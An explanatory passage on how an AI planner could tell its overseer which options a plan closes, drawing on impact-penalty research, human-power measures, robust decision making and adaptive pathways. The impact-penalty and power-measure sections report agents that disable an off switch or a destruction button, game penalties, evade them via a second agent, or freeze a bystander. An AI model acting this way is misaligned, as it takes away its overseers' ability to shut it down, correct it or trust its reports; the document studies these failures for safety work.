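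One correction is to compare with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, since the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway. This baseline caused a different problem in another test, where the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline. Several versions of the agent saved the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

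Turner and colleagues avoided both results by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step. This baseline can miss delayed harm unless the agent also simulates what happens next, and in 2020 Krakovna and colleagues described a case that simulation does not fix. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent takes the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door later. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended going back to comparing with inaction from the beginning.

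| Baseline | Example of what goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The world as the agent found it | The agent takes away the diner's sushi |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent saves the vase and then lets it break |
| The world if the agent skips its latest action | The agent leaves the door open |

In their review of this work, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) argue that some undoing is desirable. For example, people want a robot to close the door behind it. But if the robot reverses a change it made long ago, it may hurt people who have come to rely on that change.

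Doing nothing can also be a terrible option. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a driver on a winding road, who will crash by doing nothing. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car looks harmless. Stopping halfway through a database move is similarly bad, because it leaves half of the company's records in each system. If the agent compares its next step with stopping there, almost any way of finishing will seem to preserve options. An overseer would learn more from a comparison with pausing properly, which might mean copying the moved records back first.

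In these experiments, the agents misbehaved because the penalty was part of their reward. A figure in an option report doesn't directly give the planner a reason to misbehave this way, unless someone also rewards it for reporting small losses. But a bad baseline would still mislead the overseer. "This step closes a third of your options" is useful only if the overseer knows what the planner is comparing the step with.

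### The agent's options and the overseer's

A more basic problem is that relative reachability and attainable utility both describe what the agent can still do, which is why Naiff and Goel call them *indexical*. This makes no difference in a puzzle with one player, but when an overseer is present, an agent can keep all its own options while the overseer loses some.

The off switch shows most clearly why it matters whether a penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, the agent would be shut down within two steps unless it disabled a switch. Shutdown would reduce its ability on every auxiliary goal to zero, so disabling the switch counts as a gain compared with doing nothing. A penalty that covers only losses is therefore zero for disabling the switch, and the agents with such a penalty disabled it. Turner and colleagues' formula uses absolute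 values, so it also penalises gains. With this penalty and a simulation of the steps that followed, the agent left the switch alone.

Penalising an agent's gains in ability also discourages useful changes, and the agent may be able to evade the penalty. Naiff and Goel report an earlier finding that an agent can do this by building a second agent, whose abilities do not count as its own.

Later theoretical work suggested that the conflict over the off switch extends beyond one test. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) summarises a finding by Turner and co-authors that most reward functions favour keeping many future choices available. An agent can pursue more goals while it is running and has resources, so staying in that position is useful for many different goals. These are mathematical results about idealised agents, and they do not show how often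 a particular trained system will resist its overseer. But they give a reason not to use the agent's flexibility as a measure of the overseer's.

In the database example, the agent can keep its options while the company loses some, or the reverse. Suppose the agent deletes the old database but keeps an encrypted copy that only it can open. The agent's own score does not fall, because it can still restore everything, but the company can now go back only if the agent cooperates. Or suppose the agent finishes the move and gives up its administrator password. It loses nearly all its options, while the company loses none. An option report based on the agent's own score would omit the first case and warn about the second.

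### Measuring a person's power

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have proposed measuring people's options directly, in Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and again in Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They define power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. For each goal g that a person might have, the agent estimates C(g), the probability that the person would attain it, with a discount for delay. The person's power, in bits, is:

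power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

Someone who can bring about any one of four outcomes for certain has 2 bits of power, because log₂ 4 is 2. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, the squared probabilities add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, and the power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more than unreliable ones.

In the database example, suppose the company might want to be on either the new system or the old one. It can certainly stay on the new one, and it has a 90% chance of switching back successfully. The sum is 1 + 0.81, which gives 0.86 bits. If deletion leaves only a rebuild with a 50% chance of success, the sum falls to 1.25, which gives 0.32 bits.

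C(g) depends on what the person would actually do, including their mistakes, so adding options can reduce power. Heitzig and Potham model someone who usually picks the right action but makes mistakes more often as the number of options grows. If the right action is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as any particular wrong one, power is highest with about six options. A planner that only counted options would keep adding more.

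The near-duplicate objection still applies. Under one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, only the number of goals at each level of attainability matters, not which goals they are. When every outcome is certain, the measure is the logarithm of the number of attainable goals. If the planner splits "restore the database" into ten slightly different goals, the company appears to have more power.

The 2025 paper includes a small test in which a robot trained to increase a simulated person's power shared a grid with that person, who was behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This shows that the measure can produce helpful behaviour in one simple setting with one simulated person.

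Heitzig and Potham also find that such an agent would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it. The agent's help increases what people can achieve, so destroying it would permanently lower their measured power. The encrypted copy of the database raises the same problem, because the company's score stays high if the agent predicts that it will restore the data on request, even though the company depends entirely on the agent. A planner should therefore also report which options the overseer would have without the planner's help.

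### When one person's gain is another's loss

An agent's actions can also affect people who never asked for its help. Yang and colleagues tested this in small simulated grids shared by a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to help only the user. The assistant could move boxes that blocked people's way. The researchers measured *empowerment*, which is how much a person's actions influence where things end up, looking three steps ahead. If the result is the same whatever the bystander does, the bystander's empowerment is zero.

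One version of the assistant tried to increase the user's empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and helped with it. The most capable assistant, which could move any box and also freeze the bystander for three steps, had both the highest and the lowest rates of disempowering the bystander. The bystander lost empowerment in 96% of grids when this assistant helped with an inferred goal, and in 27% when it maximised the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them.

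Measured disempowerment also depends on the baseline. Yang and colleagues compared each trained assistant with one that acted at random. In some grids the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box there because moving it never helped the user. A random assistant would sometimes have moved it, so the bystander counted as disempowered. A comparison with an assistant that did nothing would have shown no loss. No formula can settle whether a planner should report help it chose not to give, because that depends on the planner's duties.

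A total can also stay the same when one option replaces another. Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment could be unchanged if an agent destroyed a vase and put a dish of sushi in its place. The person would have as much influence as before, but over different things, so someone who wanted the vase could not tell from the score that it was gone.

Adding up several people's scores hides even more. When Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, it increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 grids where the original assistant had reduced it. In the rest it made no significant difference, and the user reached fewer goals. The researchers weighted both people equally but acknowledged that there is no correct weighting. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives more weight to people with little power. At its basic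 setting, if one person loses their last choice between two options, no gain to one other person who already has such a choice can make up for it, but large enough gains to two others can, unless the designer chooses a stricter setting.

An agent that acts on a combined score has to settle these weights in advance. A planner that writes a report can instead list the losses separately for each party and let the overseer decide whose loss matters most. For the database, it could say that the company will be unable to switch back, that the old supplier will lose a customer who might have returned, and that customers who wanted their old records erased will get what they asked for.

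## Finding the conditions under which a plan fails

An option report also has to give the conditions under which the plan fails. A full list of the plan's assumptions would be long, and most of them would never matter. Since the early 1990s, researchers at RAND have developed methods for finding the few that do. These methods don't need an agreed probability for each assumption, so they also work under deep uncertainty.

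### Assumption-based planning

James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed *assumption-based planning* to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners start with a written plan and list its assumptions, including unstated ones. An assumption is *load-bearing* if the plan would fail without it, and *vulnerable* if it could turn out to be false during the plan's lifetime. Planners then concentrate on the assumptions that are both.

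In the database example, the agent plans to delete the old database now. It might sort the assumptions like this:

| Assumption | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|
| The new database works | Yes | Yes |
| The company will not want its old system back | Yes | Yes |
| The new host will not go bankrupt this month | Yes | Hardly |
| The price of storage will stay the same | No | Yes |

For each of the first two assumptions, the planners choose a *signpost*, which is an event or trend that would show the assumption starting to fail. They can also take *shaping actions*, which make failure less likely, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for it. A signpost for the new database might be the number of customer records that differ between the two systems. Testing the new system on last year's accounts and fixing any errors would be a shaping action, and keeping the old database would be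 a hedging action. Deleting the old database would remove the hedge, and also the signpost, because the company would have nothing to compare the new records with.

The method needs no computer model, but someone has to think of the right assumptions. Someone who checks them one at a time can also easily miss a combination, because a plan might survive either of two failures but not both together.

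### Testing a plan in many futures

Computers can search for such combinations. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes *robust decision making*, a method that runs plans through hundreds to millions of simulated futures, each with one combination of values for everything uncertain. The aim is to find a *robust* plan, which does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it is rarely the best.

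Robust decision making starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails, rather than looking for the best plan for a forecast, as a conventional analysis does. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how this worked for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and it did not account for climate change.

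To frame the problem, the people involved first agree on the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control, how to measure success, and a model that connects these. The water agency counted its plan as failing if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate. It considered six uncertain factors, including the future climate and the price of imported water.

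RAND then simulated the 2005 plan in 200 futures, and it failed in 120. The count is useful mainly for comparing plans and for finding out what the failures have in common. It doesn't mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing, because nobody had shown that the futures were equally likely.

A statistical analysis found that the plan failed only when rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the share of rain reaching the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change reduced water imports more than expected. If any of these three conditions was missing, the plan generally did well. A list of separate assumptions could easily have missed this combination.

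The last step is to look for a better plan and test it in the same futures. RAND tested a version in which the agency kept its immediate actions but also checked the gap between supply and demand every five years, and took corrective action if the gap grew too large. This alone cut the number of failures from 120 to about 30. The agency eventually chose a version that recycled more water and stored more from wet years, which failed in 25 futures. A plan with every available improvement would have removed nearly all the failures, but it would have been the hardest to carry out.

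A fixed target is less helpful in futures where every plan fails. In a severe enough drought, all the plans would miss the agency's cost limit, and a count of failures would not show which one coped best. Analysts therefore often use *regret*, which is the difference between what a choice yields in a given future and what the best choice for that future would have yielded. When the outcomes are costs, the formula is:

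regret of plan s in future f = cost of s in f − lowest cost of any available plan in f

A plan can turn out terribly and still have zero regret if every alternative would have been at least as bad. One common rule, *minimax regret*, is to choose the plan whose largest regret in any future is smallest.

### Describing the failures in a few variables

A database of thousands of simulated failures is of little use to an overseer. *Scenario discovery* tries to summarise it with a short rule, such as "the plan fails if rainfall drops by 10% and imports fall". Analysts call such a rule a *box*, because it sets upper or lower limits on a few variables. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, gives two measures of how good a box is:

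- Coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures
- Density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

A rule with low coverage misses many failures, and a rule with low density gives many false alarms. In machine learning, coverage is called recall and density is called precision.

Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert tested the method in 2010 on a proposal for the United States to get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They had simulated the policy in 882 futures with nine uncertain factors, and they looked for what the most expensive tenth had in common. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the analysis on their data, with small numerical differences.

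The algorithm starts with a box that contains all 882 futures, 89 of which are high-cost. It tries cutting a thin slice off each side, keeps the cut that most improves the box, and repeats. Each cut tends to raise the density, but eventually the cuts also remove high-cost futures, so the coverage falls. The analyst can stop after any cut.

| Factors in the rule | Futures in the box | High-cost futures in the box | Coverage | Density |
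|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |
| 4 | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| 3 | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |

The six-factor rule never gives a false alarm, but it misses almost half of the high-cost futures and is hard to remember. The three-factor rule is easy to put into words: the policy is likely to be expensive if biomass is scarce, the backstop supply of biomass is expensive, and demand falls by less than about 4% when prices rise by 10%.

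The analysis dropped the fourth factor, the cost of making fuel from cellulose, because its apparent effect could easily have been due to chance. This lowered density by five points but made the rule simpler. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) criticises the standard algorithm for its tendency to overfit, or treat chance patterns in the sample as real, and for leaving part of the trade-off between coverage and density unexplored.

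Which box to report depends on how the overseer will use it. Coverage matters more if the rule only prompts someone to take another look, because false alarms then do little harm, but density matters more if the rule stops the whole project. Even the three-factor rule left out 21 of the 89 high-cost futures, and the algorithm couldn't find a second rule that described those well. A planner that reports such a rule should also report the share of failures the rule misses, or the overseer may assume that the plan is safe everywhere else.

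### The Colorado River study

One of the most extensive uses of robust decision making in a formal planning study was on the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people. An agreement from 1922 splits 15 million acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot) equally between two groups of American states, four upstream and three downstream. A treaty from 1944 allots Mexico another 1.5 million. In 2010 the seven states and the US Bureau of Reclamation began to study whether the river could meet its commitments over the next 50 years. RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012) explains that RAND researchers joined the study team to help find the system's weaknesses and evaluate ways to deal with them.

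The Bureau already had a model that simulated the river and its 12 reservoirs month by month. The team combined many possible sequences of river flow with six demand projections and two sets of operating rules to make 23,508 futures. Each flow sequence came from historical records, evidence about the climate of earlier centuries, or climate models. The U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit's *New generation water planners confronts change along Colorado River* reports more than 100,000 simulations in total.

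Lempert (2016), in *Modeling Uncertainty in IAV*, notes that the study tracked 26 measures of performance, covering water supply, energy, recreation and the environment. The search for vulnerabilities concentrated on two of them. The upstream states had to let at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year flow downstream, averaged over any ten years, and the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, had to stay above 1,000 feet.

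Existing management missed both targets in many futures. At Lake Mead, the downstream states were vulnerable if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. The other uncertainties, including demand, mattered less. The historical record already included conditions this dry, so even someone who doubted the climate models had reason to take the result seriously. The upstream states were vulnerable to a decline in flow that appeared only in climate projections.

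The participants then put together four portfolios of possible responses, such as desalination, reuse of wastewater, and conservation in cities and on farms. One portfolio emphasised reliability and another the environment. A third contained every response in either of these, and the fourth contained only the responses in both. Each year, the simulation checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the flow over the previous five years. If these dropped below set values, it started the next most cost-effective response in the portfolio.

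In futures with declining supply, the reliability and all-inclusive portfolios kept Lake Mead from becoming critically low in the most years, and they cost 5.5 to 7.5 billion dollars a year. The environmental portfolio cost 4.75 to 5.25 billion but protected the lake less well. The states and the Bureau could act without first determining which future was coming, and they have since gone ahead with the options with the least regret.

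A 2015 follow-up by Bloom at RAND, which Lempert also summarises, compared these adaptive strategies with two fixed ones. Continuing with existing management had the highest regret in dry futures, and carrying out every option had the highest regret in wet ones. The adaptive strategies were more balanced, but they still led to too little spending in the driest futures and too much in the wettest, because a few dry years aren't enough to tell whether the river is in long-term decline.

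Bloom turned the results into a strategy with a decision point. If the river stays about as dry as it has been recently, its managers should add 2.1 million acre-feet a year of new supply or savings by 2030. If the evidence by then points to a severe decline, they should raise this to more than 3.6 million over the following decade. (When a switch like this has to start depends on how long each response takes to build.) Bloom also found that if the chance of a severe decline is about 30%, everything in the portfolios will probably not be enough, and the region will need bigger changes, such as new water markets and pricing. The analysis gave the probability of a severe decline at which the managers should change course, which they could compare with their own beliefs, but it didn't estimate how likely such a decline was.

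*Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) cites the unexpected severity and length of the drought since then as evidence that the basin faces deep uncertainty. The study helped the states agree on what threatened the river, but agreeing on who should give up water is much harder.

### Stress-testing the deletion

The same approach works for the database example, without a simulation. Suppose we know only that the chance of a fault is between 1% and 20%. The table gives the expected cost of each choice at each fault rate, in thousands of dollars, and its regret compared with the better choice at the same fault rate.

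| Chance of a fault | Cost of deleting | Cost of keeping | Regret of deleting | Regret of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 20.5 | 0 | 15.5 |
| 4.4% | 22.2 | 22.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 20% | 100 | 30 | 70 | 0 |

The maximum regret is 70 for deleting the old database and 15.5 for keeping it, so keeping it is the minimax-regret choice. Deleting it is the worse choice above the 4.4% threshold calculated earlier.

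That threshold is more useful to an overseer than the expected saving of $25,000, which depends on the agent's guess of 10%. An overseer who believes the true figure is 3% can't tell from the saving what to do, but can compare 3% with the threshold and approve the deletion. A colleague who believes the figure is 12% can use the threshold to object. They can also see that this figure is what they disagree about and check it, perhaps by asking the supplier how often similar moves have gone wrong.

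But the threshold doesn't show how much is at stake. An overseer who is unsure whether the fault rate is 3% or 12% also needs to know that the regret could be as high as 70 for wrongly deleting but only 15.5 for wrongly keeping. So the report should give both regrets along with the threshold.

A single estimate can hide the assumption it depends on, as a 2007 debate in the US Congress shows. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government had agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks, and Congress was deciding whether to renew the scheme. According to Lempert and colleagues, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that without the scheme, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 factors over thousands of simulations and found that two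 mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than 40 billion dollars in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay. If Congress paid almost any share above zero, the scheme would save taxpayers money. Members of Congress, who went on to renew the scheme, were well placed to judge that assumption, but the official estimates did not show that the answer depended on it.

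With more than one uncertain factor, a single threshold is no longer enough, and scenario discovery becomes useful. Suppose the cost of rebuilding the records is also uncertain. Take every whole-number fault rate from 1% to 20% and ten rebuilding costs from 100 to 1,000, which makes 200 futures. Deletion is the worse choice in 138 of them. Three possible rules for when not to delete are:

| Do not delete if | Coverage | Density |
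|---|---|---|
| The fault rate is at least 5% | 94% | 81% |
| The fault rate is at least 5% and rebuilding costs at least 300 | 89% | 96% |
| The fault rate is at least 5% and rebuilding costs at least 500 | 70% | 100% |

The middle rule is probably the best to report. It fits in one sentence and is wrong in only 5 of the 128 futures it describes. It misses 15 of the bad futures, most of which combine a low fault rate with a high rebuilding cost.

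### Objections and replies

The results depend on which futures the analyst includes. If the agent had put the fault rate between 1% and 7%, the maximum regret of deleting would be 11.5 instead of 70, while that of keeping would still be 15.5. Minimax regret would then favour deletion. Whoever sets the upper limit can decide the outcome, and a planner that wants to finish its task has a reason to set it low. The 4.4% threshold is the same for both ranges, which is another reason to report it. But the threshold accounts only for the uncertainties the agent has listed. If the agent never considers that a merger might force the company back to its old system, no range of fault rates will reveal the problem.

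One reply is to search for futures that would overturn the conclusion. An early RAND study of climate policy compared a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax combined with technology subsidies, using 1,611 futures and 30 uncertain factors. The combination looked more robust, but the researchers had based this on only six of the factors. They then ran a search algorithm over the others for most of the time they spent writing the paper, and found no plausible counterexample. This is good evidence that the conclusion holds within the model, but a search can't find a danger that the model leaves out.

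Different measures of robustness can also rank the same plans differently. With a fault rate between 1% and 7%, minimax regret favours deleting the database. A more cautious rule, which compares only each plan's highest cost, favours keeping it, because that cost is 23.5 for keeping and 35 for deleting. Neither rule is mistaken. The cautious one leaves out how much the company would save by deleting if the fault rate turned out to be low, and an overseer may or may not want to leave that out. Analysts who use robust decision making usually say that the people affected should choose the measure, and that the analysis should show them the trade-offs instead of a single ranking. Recent research on reservoirs in the Colorado basin offers a way for them to refine this choice after seeing how the measures differ. This seems sensible, though it also lets people pick whichever measure supports the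 plan they already prefer.

A more practical objection is that many organisations can't afford to build a detailed model, and optimising a plan for many goals across thousands of futures is still difficult. The Colorado team avoided part of the expense by using a model that the Bureau already had and trusted. Researchers have also proposed building quick, rough models from expert judgement and testing how many futures an analysis needs. For a choice as simple as the database deletion, a few lines of arithmetic are enough.

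It is also unclear which algorithm finds the best rules. In *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) point out that earlier comparisons each used their own test cases, often designed with a particular algorithm in mind, so their results are hard to compare or generalise. They propose a standard set of tests in which the researcher knows the true shape of the failure region. Boxes fit some shapes badly. In the database example, the dangerous futures lie above a curve, because a high rebuilding cost makes even a small fault rate dangerous, and a box can only approximate that region. When ter Horst and colleagues tested an algorithm that draws slanted boundaries, it did not outperform the two established methods, though it might be expected to fit such shapes better. Slanted rules are also harder to explain to the people who have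 to use them.

Usually an algorithm searches for robust plans and presents the decision-makers with a large set to choose from. Shavazipour, Kwakkel and Miettinen (2025), in *Interactive multi-scenario multi-objective robust optimization for decision-making under deep uncertainty*, let the decision-makers direct the search themselves. They list less computation and greater confidence in the result among the benefits, and expect the approach to be especially useful when there are more than about ten objectives. Experiments like those that Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) ran on scenario discovery, in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, could test whether people understand and use such analyses well. If an AI planner let its overseer direct the search, the overseer could ask for a wider range of fault rates, or add the possible merger, before the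 agent settles on a plan.

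## Working out when each option closes

A rule such as "do not delete if the fault rate is at least 5%" identifies the dangerous futures, but an overseer also needs to know how long each alternative will stay available. Water managers have studied this problem for more than a decade, because flood defences can take decades to build and nobody knows how fast the climate will change in the meantime.

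*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a method in which a plan is a series of measures, each replacing the previous one when it is no longer good enough. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the Netherlands, where the government had to change its regulations and update existing plans when new national climate scenarios appeared. Planners therefore began identifying the conditions under which a measure would fail before estimating when it would fail. For example, if a dike can cope with half a metre of sea-level rise, a new forecast changes the year in which the dike is expected to become inadequate, but not the amount of rise it can cope with.

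### From tipping points to a plan

Planners first define success in terms they can measure. They then test the current policy against a range of futures, using methods such as scenario discovery, and list actions that could help where the policy falls short.

For each measure, they then look for the *tipping point*, the condition under which the measure stops meeting its objective. The date when this happens is the measure's *sell-by date*, which differs between scenarios and only has to be roughly right. Haasnoot and colleagues would accept an answer such as "within 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest".

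Planners then put the measures in order. A *pathway* is a sequence in which each new measure starts when the previous one reaches its tipping point. Planners drop sequences that are impossible or make little sense, such as starting with a huge project that may never be necessary and that they could build later just as well. The remaining pathways all meet the objective, but their costs and side effects differ, so people with different values may prefer different ones.

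The finished plan lists the steps to take now, including those taken only to keep later measures possible. It also lists the signposts to watch and a *trigger* for each, which is the value at which a prepared response begins.

### Reading a pathway map

Planners usually draw the result like a metro map. Time runs from left to right, each measure is a line, and a line ends at the measure's tipping point. Transfer stations show where it is possible to change to another measure. In an example from the 2013 paper, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and there are four possible replacements:

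| Measure | How long it works | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 years in every scenario | Nothing needed |
| B | About five years | A, C or D |
| C | 100 years, except in scenario X | A, B or D, if X happens |
| D | 100 years in every scenario | Nothing needed |

The map shows only which routes work, so planners put a scorecard of costs and side effects next to it. Measure B needs a replacement almost immediately, but it may still be worth choosing if it is cheap and five years are enough to find out whether scenario X is coming. Delaying the construction of a factory can be worthwhile for the same reason.

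*Lock-in* means that one choice makes later ones impossible or difficult. The map has no transfer station between the two lines if changing is impossible, but it has one if changing is only difficult, which can make the change look easier than it is. Some researchers therefore add a *transfer cost* to each change, such as the cost of removing an earlier structure. In the database example, deletion raises this cost from 50 to 500, but a map without transfer costs would show going back as possible with or without the deletion.

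### The Rhine delta

Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores water from the Rhine for dry summers. A dam separates it from the sea. They defined success as 100 years with no floods, no damage to nature, and a shortage of fresh water no more than about once in ten years. Their scenarios included a sea-level rise of 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100 and a national population of 12 to 24 million.

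The managers currently drain surplus water into the sea by gravity, which becomes harder as the sea rises. They could let the lake rise with the sea and build higher dikes around it, or keep the lake at its present level and install large pumps. Either would prevent floods, but the pumps only make sense if the lake stays low, which rules out raising it to store more fresh water. The table shows how this affects eight of the ten measures for supplying fresh water. Lake levels are relative to the Dutch national datum, which is close to mean sea level.

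| Measure for supplying fresh water | Works until about | Compatible with the pumps? |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the lake to +0.1 m | 2050–2060 | No |
| Use water more efficiently in the regions | 2050–2070 | Yes |
| Let the lake fall to −0.6 m in dry periods | 2060–2070 | Yes |
| Raise the lake to +0.6 m in spring | 2070–2090 | No |
| Let the lake fall to −0.8 m in dry periods | 2100 | Yes |
| Raise the lake to +1.1 m in spring | After 2100 | No |
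| Grow crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 | Yes |
| Turn farmland over to nature or towns | After 2100 | Yes |

A planner responsible only for floods would see two adequate measures and might choose the pumps because they cost less. That choice would eliminate three ways of supplying fresh water, and the loss would affect farmers and water companies several decades later.

The researchers expected the current policy to last about 30 years and saw no need for a much higher lake before 2080. Their plan therefore starts with small steps, making lake levels more flexible and water use more efficient. To keep the higher lake possible, the government could restrict building outside the dikes, and whenever a sluice needed replacing, engineers could design the new one for a wider range of lake levels. The researchers also drew preferred pathways for three imagined outlooks, one favouring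 government control, one the environment and one free markets. More efficient water use was an acceptable first step under all three. People who disagree about the later stages of a plan can still approve the early ones, provided they know where their preferred routes separate.

Newer modelling soon suggested that the original dates matched a much stricter target than intended: one water shortage in 100 years, rather than one in ten. Under the intended target, the current policy might last 50 years instead of 30. The date on which a measure fails therefore depends heavily on how much failure people will accept, so a planner that reports a date should also give the target it used.

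The pumps and the higher lake also conflicted less than they appeared to on the map. The Delta Programme, the Dutch government's plan for floods and fresh water, later chose to add pumps in the near term and still listed a higher lake among its long-term options. The researchers had described their case as an illustration with many simplifications, and its dates came from expert judgement and preliminary models.

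### The Thames Estuary

London has used a similar approach since 2012. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, has protected the city from storm surges since 1983. The Thames Estuary 2100 Plan covers what should happen as the sea rises and the defences age. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) lists ten indicators. One is sea level, which helps the agency judge when to raise the river walls and when to build a new barrier. The agency checks the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

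These reviews have brought work forward. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews* summarises the 2021 findings that sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated in recent decades and that climate change was making the defences deteriorate faster. The agency and its partners then decided to raise the defences sooner than planned, as Marine Industry News' *Thames Estuary flood defence work pulled forward because of climate change* reported.

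The barrier itself may also need replacing earlier. RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) cites an August 2026 Financial Times report in which unnamed officials said it could need replacing between 2050 and 2060 instead of in 2070. The gates have closed more than 220 times, including 50 times in 2013 and 2014, and by 2035 they may close 50 times a year. Heavy use wears them out and interferes with repairs. If the officials are right, the deadline for deciding on a new barrier also comes 10 to 20 years earlier, because a new barrier will take just as long to plan and build.

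A measure can also fail in more than one way. The barrier, for example, could wear out while its gates are still high enough to hold back the sea. A planner that tracked only sea level would then get the date wrong, so it should estimate a separate date for each way of failing and work to the earliest.

Keeping later options open also requires money and legal powers. In a letter published as UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*, the plan's advisers asked the environment secretary for long-term funding and for the plan to have legal force in land-use decisions. Without that force, a council could allow new buildings on land needed for a future flood wall.

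### How early a warning has to come

By the time a measure reaches its tipping point, it is usually too late to prepare the next one. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, therefore count back from the tipping point by the *lead time*, which is how long it takes to study, prepare and carry out the next measure. The result is the last moment when people can choose that measure without a period of inadequate protection.

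Lead times vary, so several deadlines can come before a single tipping point. A measure that takes 20 years to build stops being available long before one that takes two. Someone who waits until the current measure is about to fail may therefore have only the quick measures left, even though the map showed many more.

The warning has to arrive before these deadlines, and whether it does depends on the signpost. Flood damage is convincing evidence that protection is inadequate, but serious floods are rare, and the damage also depends on what people have built. Global sea level is less directly tied to what people care about, but it fluctuates less and can show a trend sooner. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend watching several signposts of both kinds.

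They also tested how soon some signposts would reveal climate change. They simulated many possible weather records for a world that warms by 4°C by 2100, and applied a statistical test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing is changing. In half of the records, the test detected a drying trend between about 2025 and 2035. It detected a change in average summer river flow about ten years later.

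A stricter test gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. A false alarm can lead to an expensive project that nobody needed, while a missed or late signal can lead to a flood. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest starting research and preparation on a weak signal, with up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, but normally waiting for a strong signal, with less than a 5% chance, before major construction. But if a defence takes 20 to 30 years to build, managers may have to act on a weak signal, and sometimes waiting for any signal is too risky.

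### The last useful report about the database

Suppose the company in the database example keeps its old database for a month, as the earlier calculation recommended. Its hosting ends on day 30, and the supplier then erases the data. To extend the hosting, the company has to place an order at least 10 days earlier, and the overseer needs 3 days to answer a message. The deadline for the agent's report is:

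last useful report = closing date − lead time − time the overseer needs
= day 30 − 10 days − 3 days = day 17

A report on day 18 would be just as accurate, but the overseer's answer would come a day too late. An approval prompt would not help. The option disappears if nobody does anything, so the agent would have no action to ask about on day 20 and would never send a prompt.

The 3 days should be realistic for this overseer at this time. If the answer might take 6 days because of a public holiday, the deadline moves to day 14. The agent also has to check whether anything else closes the option sooner. Suppose it plans to change the format of the customer records on day 12, and the old system cannot read the new format. The easy way back disappears that day, so the report is due by day 9. An agent that looked only at the hosting contract would send the report on day 17, five days after the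 option had gone.

It can be tempting to send the report as early as possible, but the evidence improves with time. Suppose the agent compares a sample of records in the two systems every day. If the new database is sound, an average of one record a day doesn't match, for harmless reasons. If it is faulty, the average is two. The agent adds up the mismatches and recommends extending the hosting if the total reaches a trigger. If mismatches occur independently of one another, the chances of error are:

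| Day of the check | Trigger (total mismatches) | Chance of a false alarm if the database is sound | Chance of missing a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 13% | 22% |
| 10 | 15 | 8% | 10% |
| 17 | 25 | 4% | 5% |

Waiting until day 17 makes both errors much less likely, so the agent has a reason to postpone the format change, which would otherwise force the company to decide by day 9 on weaker evidence. The agent could also respond to a weak signal on day 5 by starting something inexpensive, such as testing the new system on last year's accounts, and leave the hosting decision until later.

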